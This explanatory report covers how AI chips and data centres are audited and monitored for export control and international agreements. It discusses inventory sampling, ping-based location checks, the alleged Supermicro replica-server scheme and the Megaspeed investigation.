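# Monitoring AI systems' network access and auditing their hardware: how it works and what it cannot show

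## What is monitored, by whom and for what purpose

Auditing AI hardware means checking which AI chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what they compute. Monitoring network access means recording the data that pass between those chips, the data that enter or leave the buildings that house them, and the connections that AI systems open while they work. The United States already uses some of these checks to enforce its export controls on chips. Researchers are designing others for international agreements on advanced AI that do not exist yet. Each state in such an agreement would want evidence that the others comply.

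People in the field call this checking *verification*, but their standards for it differ. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, require information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone broke the rules. Much monitoring meets only the broad definition.

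### Inside an AI data centre

The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that are close together, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The main hardware is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon deploy their own chips. Engineers mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which liquid carries from the chips to large outdoor chillers that satellites can photograph.

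The biggest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates its capacity as equivalent to about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a common unit.

Cables inside the site, called the *interconnect*, link chips and servers so that thousands of them can share one computation. Engineers call the traffic on these links "east-west" and the traffic between the site and the outside world "north-south". Outgoing north-south traffic is called *egress*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how an incoming request usually arrives encrypted at a router on the edge of the site, is decrypted by a gateway behind the router, and travels over an internal network to the right server. A monitoring device in front of the gateway therefore records encrypted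 data, while one behind it can often record the plain text.

The chips do two main jobs. In *training*, they run a model over a large body of data and adjust, step by step, the numbers that determine its behaviour, called *weights*. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *inference*, the chips run the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Both jobs use *compute*, the amount of calculation available or used, which analysts often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations. Since the same chips can usually do either job, a count of chips gives an upper limit on how much an operator could compute but doesn't show what the operator used them for.

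To compare chips, US export law uses *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, and so does one that performs 1,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length makes such chips comparable. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, agreed to consider sales to China and Macau case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200. It kept its presumption of refusal for faster chips. TPP measures peak speed, so a chip's TPP is the same whether or not the chip is in use.

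### Why regulators settled on compute

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, and anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern. Large-scale use is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical, so their owners can deny people access to them. Officials can measure and count computing power. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production.

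A regulator who wanted to count new AI chips at the source would have only a handful of companies to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

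Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead. Both look like worse options, because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up hardly any physical space.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that tracing hardware shipments misses developers who rent data-centre capacity in another country. The United States has begun to regulate such remote use through a rule in force since 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

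### Four things to watch

Monitoring can cover the hardware, the traffic between chips, the traffic that crosses the site's boundary, or the connections an AI system makes while it works.

Monitoring hardware can show how many chips there are, what type they are, where they are and who owns them. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Analysts traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. They used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers should do better. But even a complete and accurate register of chips and addresses would not show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI says outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the compute in finished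 data centres.

Traffic between chips can help show what they are computing. Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging partial results, in a pattern that can differ from that of chips serving many separate users. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a link, could reveal more than the pattern. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps on the internal network would capture the tensors, the arrays of numbers on which the computation operates. This is about as close to the computation as an outside device can get, but it also poses the greatest risk to the operator, because the copied data may expose the model's weights.

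Checkers monitor traffic at the boundary to see whether the operator's account explains everything that went in and came out. Cankaya and colleagues propose taking a *hash commitment* of all this traffic, a short fingerprint handed over at the time, against which a checker can later compare any piece of the original data. They acknowledge that a record at the boundary does not directly stop anyone from running a secret job inside, but is meant to make it hard to carry the results out unnoticed. They also say that the method depends on someone physically watching the site, because a fingerprint of the traffic on the known cables would miss anything sent over another cable.

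The connections an AI system makes are a more recent concern. Many systems now work as agents that search the web, run code and call on other companies' services during a task. A log of these connections, together with the prompts and outputs around them, can show what a system did and which outside systems it reached. Many AI companies already run classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds, over their own inference traffic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using them to detect banned research in all prompts, tool use and outputs. Companies could add a new forbidden topic with little difficulty. Proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive would be much harder, because a company can easily open its logs but has no comparably easy way to show that nothing ran outside them.

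### How often, and by whom

A one-off audit establishes how things stood on the day, so an inspector who counts the chips in a hall in March has no evidence about April. Routine auditing repeats the check at intervals or on samples. Under the January 2026 export rule, for example, an independent US laboratory must review every shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose a representative sample to test. Some foreign data centres with a special US authorisation must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

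Continuous surveillance, such as a tap on a cable, closes the gaps between visits but gathers far more information about operators who have done nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald would combine constant automated location checks, occasional video inspections, and physical visits for high-risk exports or when something looks suspicious. Money is a large part of the reason. On-site inspections are effective but take many hours of skilled work, and BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave a shortfall.

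The parties that could monitor AI hardware differ in what they can see and how far they can be trusted. An operator has the best view of its own data centre but also the clearest motive to misreport what happens there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. A chipmaker knows what it sold and can build reporting functions into its chips, but it knows less about who ends up with them, because many pass through server builders, distributors and small resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia is not legally responsible for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" of a planned diversion, though it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

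A national regulator can demand records, refuse licences and impose penalties, but it lacks staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to share the work, though no such system currently exists.

A rival state has the least access and the most reason for distrust. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Acting alone, a state can use satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It needs the other side's permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Chips that report their own location or unauthorised use require agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers. A state acting alone can therefore monitor mostly buildings, purchases and power use, and it usually needs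 consent to examine the computing itself closely.

The purposes of monitoring also differ. Export enforcement mainly aims to catch violations, and Avellar and Grunewald divide this task into checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. For monitoring between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detection, deterrence and confidence-building, which means letting a compliant party show that it complies. A compliant state benefits from a check only if the check can show its compliance, and a check that is good at flagging possible violations can still be bad at showing compliance.

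### Provers, verifiers and four subgoals

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security. The *prover* owns the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the *verifier* checks them. The prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a government body or a third party. The prover may give a false account, and an inspection may leak the prover's weights or methods. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to check the claims, where possible, with technology that lets them test a model without obtaining a copy.

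In their framework the prover first declares which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. Declared use is whatever it has reported in this way, and everything else is undeclared. The verifier then has four subgoals:

- **1A:** check that declared uses are as claimed, for instance that a model really came out of the training run that the prover described.
- **1B:** check that declared uses comply with the rules. A prover might report quite honestly that it trained a model on prohibited biological data.
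- **2A:** check that the prover has accounted for all large-scale computing in known data centres.
- **2B:** check that nobody has hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips that are large enough to matter.

If all four hold, then every large-scale use of AI compute complies with the rules, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. Baker and colleagues chose that threshold partly to keep inspectors away from small users and consumer devices, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at a smaller scale.

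The division into subgoals is useful mainly for finding weak points. A prover who wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where discovery is least likely, so the arrangement is about as good as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95% of violations under 1A, 1B and 2A but only 20% under 2B, its chance of catching a careful violator is close to 20%. This estimate ignores small violations under several subgoals that add up to a large one. To allow for these, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal.

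Monitoring any one thing does not cover every subgoal on the list. Counting and locating hardware mainly serves 2B. Cankaya and colleagues propose a boundary recorder that addresses 1A and 2A, but they do not address 2B. Logs of prompts, outputs and connections can provide evidence for 1B if the logs are genuine, and checking that they are falls under 1A. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each with at least one method for every subgoal.

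Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the problem by what can happen to a chip. Monitored chips may be used for a forbidden purpose, new chips may go from the factory to an unmonitored site, and existing chips may already be somewhere unknown. Baker and colleagues put the last two cases together under 2B. Separating them is useful in practice because, if officials track every new chip from the factory onwards, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins. The eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones than on policing sites that are already monitored.

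## Inspecting and counting the hardware

A hardware audit compares the operator's list of chips with what an inspector finds on site and with the records of the companies that sold and shipped them. If all three agree, the chips are probably where the operator says they are, but somebody has to explain any discrepancy.

### From the list to the server room

The operator starts by declaring an inventory. A useful inventory lists each server's model and serial number, the type and serial numbers of its chips, its position in the building, its arrival date and its seller. It has to include spares, broken units and servers still in their boxes, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a missing server from a stored one.

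A government that collects such lists from all owners and makes them report every sale, move and disposal has a chip registry. Officials could then notice a serial number that two owners claim, or one that disappears from the record after a resale. Governments have so far asked for less detailed records. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. A log of shipments does not show where chips go after they cross the border, which can be hard to establish. Another Fortune (2025) report from the same month said Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said officials did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed there.

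Next the inspector goes to the site and compares the serial numbers on the machines with those on the list. The inspector should also open a sample of the servers, switch them on and run a short test computation on each. The test shows that a server contains a working chip of roughly the right speed, which a label can't show because someone could have stuck it on any box.

Inspectors have to check the operator's list against the machines on site, and the machines against the list. They find missing servers by looking for each machine on the list, and undeclared servers by looking up each machine on site. Export enforcement depends mostly on the first check, since officials worry that chips have left the site. An agreement that limits computing power depends at least as much on the second.

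The last step is to reconcile the count with sales records. Suppose the sellers' books show that an operator received 10,400 chips, and the operator can document that it returned 300. The inspector should find 10,100. If there are only 10,000, then 100 chips are unaccounted for.

Sales records for a chip are spread across the intermediaries that handle it, so an auditor needs records from each of them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers.

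Sales records can also help investigators work backwards from a diverted machine. Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in a Chinese data centre to the server builder Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). Gigabyte has since said that a server found in Shanghai had first gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). This gives investigators a starting point but does not identify who moved the server out of Malaysia.

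Outsiders can also check a registry's total against estimates of chip sales, such as those Epoch AI derives from Nvidia's published revenue. Epoch AI starts with revenue from the data-centre division, which has made up more than 80% of Nvidia's total since 2024. It then takes the part that Nvidia labels "Compute", about 80–85% of the division's revenue in recent years. The resulting estimate is rough, partly because "Compute" also includes ordinary processors and cloud services. Comparing it with a registry might show that a large share of all chips was missing, but not whose chips they were.

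### What the count says about computing power

Once the inspector knows the type of chip, its specification sheet gives its peak speed, memory and link bandwidth, which a count alone does not. Peak speed is the most operations the chip can perform per second. Memory limits how much of a model each chip can hold, so a model with a trillion weights of one byte each needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Link bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, affects how well they can work together on one large training run. The US controls of October 2022 covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both speed and link bandwidth. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China. These chips had slower links, which kept them outside the rule even though their computing speed was still above the threshold. An inspector therefore has to record the exact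 chip model.

An inventory and a specification sheet together put an upper bound on what the site could have computed:

**compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on real work. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

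10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so this site could have completed roughly three of them in the period. Training Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have taken the site about four years.

The result estimates how much the chips could have computed, so it is the same whether they trained one model, answered millions of questions or sat idle for three months. An inspector can check the number of chips and their speed, but the 40% is an assumption about the operator's skill. An operator who reached 60% could compute one and a half times as much. The only hard limit for these chips is the figure for 100%, about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor also has to state the number format, because many chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

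The new US rule on remote use of chips depends on this kind of calculation. It covers data centres abroad that serve customers headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Unless BIS approves more, such customers may use chips with a combined TPP of at most 12 million at one data centre or across linked ones, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If the chips in the example reach their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of them reach the cap. The whole site's TPP is more than 13 times the cap. An inventory can therefore show that a small site could not break the cap, but it shows very little about compliance at a large site, which depends on who rented the chips.

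### How many servers to open

Opening every server in a large data centre takes too long, so inspectors check a sample. Let *p* be the share of servers that are not as declared. A server picked at random is in order with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* servers picked at random are all in order with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad server is therefore

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

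If 1% of servers are not as declared and the inspector checks 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of servers not as declared | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

Sampling is attractive because the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If the same share of servers is bad, 300 checks are about as likely to find one among 5,000 servers as among 50,000. At a small site the chance is slightly higher, rising to about 97% with 10 bad servers among 1,000.

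The formula assumes that the inspector chooses servers at random, without the operator's influence, and when it is too late to move anything. It also assumes that the inspector's list of servers is complete, since a sample of declared servers cannot reveal undeclared ones. Finally, it assumes that each check recognises a bad server. If checks recognise only half of the bad servers, the chance of detection in the example falls from 95% to 78%, and if they recognise none, a larger sample does not help.

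A clean result means that a site with 1% or more of its servers out of order would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the operator is 95% likely to be honest. A single bad server may be a clerk's mistake, so the sensible response is to check more servers.

Whether 1% is a good enough standard depends on the purpose. At the 10,000-chip site, 1% is about 100 chips. Their absence hardly changes the compute ceiling, but for an export official, 100 chips sent to a forbidden destination are a serious violation.

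### The alleged stand-in servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that alleges large-scale deception of inspectors. It charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer, and two other men with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. What follows is allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

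In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the case, the Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. It alleges that large quantities then went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

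As the purchases grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold, and began audits. Prosecutors say the conspirators then worked to get the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and produced false leases so that the buyer would seem to have room for all the servers.

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses for the audits, after the real servers had left. The manufacturer audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, two men allegedly relabelled some of the same replicas and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The Department of Justice calls them an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the result.

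If the allegations are true, a bigger sample would not have helped. Opening one box in a warehouse full of replicas is enough to expose the fraud, as long as the inspector can tell a replica from a server. An inspector can do that by switching on a handful of machines, but not by counting boxes and reading labels. The alleged choice of auditor also matters, because the formula assumes that the inspector wants to find something.

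Supermicro, which is not a defendant, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it maintains a "robust compliance program". An outside commentator quoted in a later Fortune (2026) article thought the compliance function had apparently failed to detect the scheme. The holds suggest its performance was more mixed, because staff noticed that the orders looked wrong but their audits could not establish whether anything was wrong.

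### The disputed count at Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, depends on how many chips it has and where they are. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, cites reports that Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. It has reportedly bought more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). US investigators are examining whether some of these GPUs went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

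According to the timeline in a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, and that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

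Nvidia's public statements in 2025 were more reassuring. In mid-November that year it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises what Bloomberg's reporters found:

- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and it was 50,000 too low.
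- Nvidia named eight data-centre operators that it had visited, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, without saying how many chips it found there.
- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia says that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

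None of these findings proves that a chip reached China. The count that was 50,000 too low was a count of sales, so Nvidia had the wrong starting figure for a reconciliation. That does not mean 50,000 chips were missing from a building. The comparison between imports and installed hardware is more worrying. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Stored equipment could account for some of that gap. Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

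Singapore's inquiry has not resolved the question either. Police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

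Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The firm is not an independent inspector, because it works for the company under investigation. Its inventory could still be useful if it lists serial numbers, which officials could match against import and sales records and check themselves on a random sample of GPUs.

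Nvidia also had a stake in the result, since it was checking one of its own large customers. It says it complied with export controls. But by December 2026, Huang had told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Workload, surprise visits and outside records

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timing a chip's replies to trusted servers met all four criteria, and timing was the more cost-effective (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Video inspections fell short on security, and Avellar and Grunewald also consider them easier to stage than a visit, for example with AI-generated footage. But they point out that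 timing reveals little about a chip in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors therefore have to do most of the checking of stored hardware, which caused trouble in both of the cases above.

If an inspector needs roughly 15 minutes to open, start and test a server, checking a sample of 300 servers takes about 75 hours, or two days for a team of five. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and checking every one would take about 4,250 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Sampling makes a visit feasible for a small agency, but it doesn't reduce the travel, the negotiations over access or the number of sites. To draw a separate conclusion about each site, inspectors need a separate sample from each.

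Repeat visits matter because an audit soon goes out of date. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have uncovered schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. Checks could be spaced out as they are for arms exports. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues describe, officials can check a deal before granting a licence, before shipment, and after delivery. Nvidia says it will continue to verify products at customers' sites after shipment (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

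Unannounced visits would leave less time for the kind of preparations that prosecutors describe. They are hard to arrange abroad, where US agents usually need the host government's consent. They also work only if inspectors test the machines properly, because checking only the labels reveals little.

Checking records that the operator does not control may be a cheaper improvement. An auditor can ask a landlord whether a lease is real, or ask a data-centre company whether it houses a customer's servers, as Bloomberg's reporters apparently did. An auditor can also check electricity bills. At Epoch AI's figure of more than 100 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, 10,000 chips in heavy use should draw about 14 megawatts, and a bill for much less power would mean many of them were idle or absent.

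Customs and procurement records can reveal diversions that no inspector saw. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found from Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips within about six months. These amounts are small compared with the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. However, C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

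## Checking where chips are by timing their replies

A signal takes time to travel, so a chip that replies quickly to a message must be close to the sender. *Ping-based location verification*, which some researchers call delay-based, uses this to narrow down where a chip could be without anyone visiting it. It works only on chips that have power and a network connection.

### From a reply to a distance

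The check needs a chip that holds a secret cryptographic key and a trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, the challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives.
4. The server confirms from the signature that this particular chip answered, and converts the time into a maximum distance.

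The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature is a simple form of attestation, a signed statement by a device about itself.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the time counts towards the distance:

**maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the operator says the chip is in Malaysia, this rules out China, whose nearest part, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within range. A cautious verifier might use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio signals travel faster than light in fibre. That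 raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

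### Several servers and a noisy network

Timing a chip's reply to one server places the chip within a circle around that server, so a chip that replies to two servers must lie where their circles overlap. If two servers 1,200 km apart each receive a reply after 7 milliseconds, each circle has a radius of 700 km and an area of about 1.5 million square kilometres. On a flat map, the overlap is a lens 200 km wide and about 720 km long, with an area of less than 100,000 square kilometres. A third server beyond one end of the lens could shorten it.

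Replies take longer than light needs to make the trip, because cables rarely run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes time to sign. If a chip is 300 km away, light needs 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If detours, queues and signing add another 3 milliseconds, the timing only shows that the chip is within 600 km, which is still true but covers four times the area of a 300 km circle.

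Repeating the check and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the queueing delay, but not the delays from detours and signing. The verifier can estimate these from past measurements and subtract them. This narrows the area where the chip could be but weakens the guarantee, because the result depends on how the network usually behaves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that private fibre lines can be faster than such estimates assume. A verifier who needs proof should rely on the physical limit and use the estimate only to decide where to investigate.

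A server's distance from the border matters more than the precision of its timing. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China on its own. Ordinary delays can easily push a reply past that limit, but they would hardly matter in Kuala Lumpur, which is much farther from China. Verifiers therefore need to choose server locations country by country, and IAPS counts placing and securing the servers among the main practical obstacles.

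Satellite positioning looks like an obvious alternative, and it is far more precise. Its trouble is that the chip's owner may want the answer to be wrong. IAPS compares three ways of locating a chip electronically:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3–100 m | Easy to falsify; signals may not reach the inside of a data centre |
| Nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi and similar | 50–500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public infrastructure; usually needs an added antenna |
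| Timing replies | 10–1,000 km | Coarse; needs many secure landmarks |

Timing a chip's replies gives only a rough location, but one that is hard to fake, which matters more for export control than precision. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The cost is low, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because the chips already contain the communication hardware and Nvidia would only have to update their built-in software.

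### Silence, changes and stolen keys

A single measurement shows where a chip could be at that moment, but regulators learn more by keeping records. IAPS suggests looking for chips that have stopped replying, that report impossible locations such as the middle of an ocean, or whose usual reply time suddenly changes. If a chip has replied in 4 milliseconds for months and now takes 9, it may have moved, or the data centre may have changed its internet provider.

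A missing reply is the hardest of these signs to interpret. Suppose an operator owns 10,000 chips and 9,900 answer. The other 100 may be broken, in boxes, switched off or in another country. Timing can't tell these cases apart, but it lets inspectors ask about 100 serial numbers instead of all 10,000. To identify those 100, officials must know which chips should answer, which is why IAPS recommends combining location checks with a chip registry.

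The method also assumes that the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might be able to extract it, and a valid signature would then no longer show where the chip is. They propose instead identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, and their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It is not yet known whether this approach would be as accurate among hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

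### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison of location checks so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published in October 2026. Feldgoise explained its findings in an interview with Tavenner. The paper compares five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods that infer a place from the networks a chip connects to, and timing.

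The paper rates only physical inspection and timing as verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. It recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, so a company that dislikes pinging could pay for inspections instead.

To compare costs, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This result holds across the range of prices and smuggling rates the team assumed, but it might not hold outside that range.

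Finding more chips per dollar also doesn't mean finding more chips overall. Suppose timing costs $1 million and finds 500 diverted chips, while inspections cost $10 million and find 3,000. Timing finds 500 chips per million dollars and inspections find 300, but an agency that used only timing would find 2,500 fewer chips than one that used only inspections. The proposal keeps inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

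They expect location checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money on avoiding the checks. They think it is impossible to know how much smuggling this added cost would deter. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain. One estimate puts the number of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000, but it extrapolates from known cases.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays an account by Tech Times, CSET puts the accuracy of timing at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and it can be too coarse to tell countries apart. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is only about 20 km from central Singapore, so timing would not reliably have shown whether the servers in Singapore's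 fraud investigation had crossed that border.

The same account warns that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a permitted location. IAPS largely agrees, and expects timing checks to deter most smugglers but not necessarily states. The method is therefore better suited to policing commercial resellers than to monitoring a rival government.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a service that reports on chips in customers' data centres. It announced the service in December 2025 as optional software that customers install themselves, mainly to keep their GPUs working properly and in use. A program on each server, called an agent, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. The agent's code is public, and the agent can't change a GPU's settings.

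Nvidia made the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in 2026 and offers it for free. It records power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the health of the links between chips, and errors. It also keeps an inventory and can check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software. This check works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can report to the service but can't use it to prove their identity, even though researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s.

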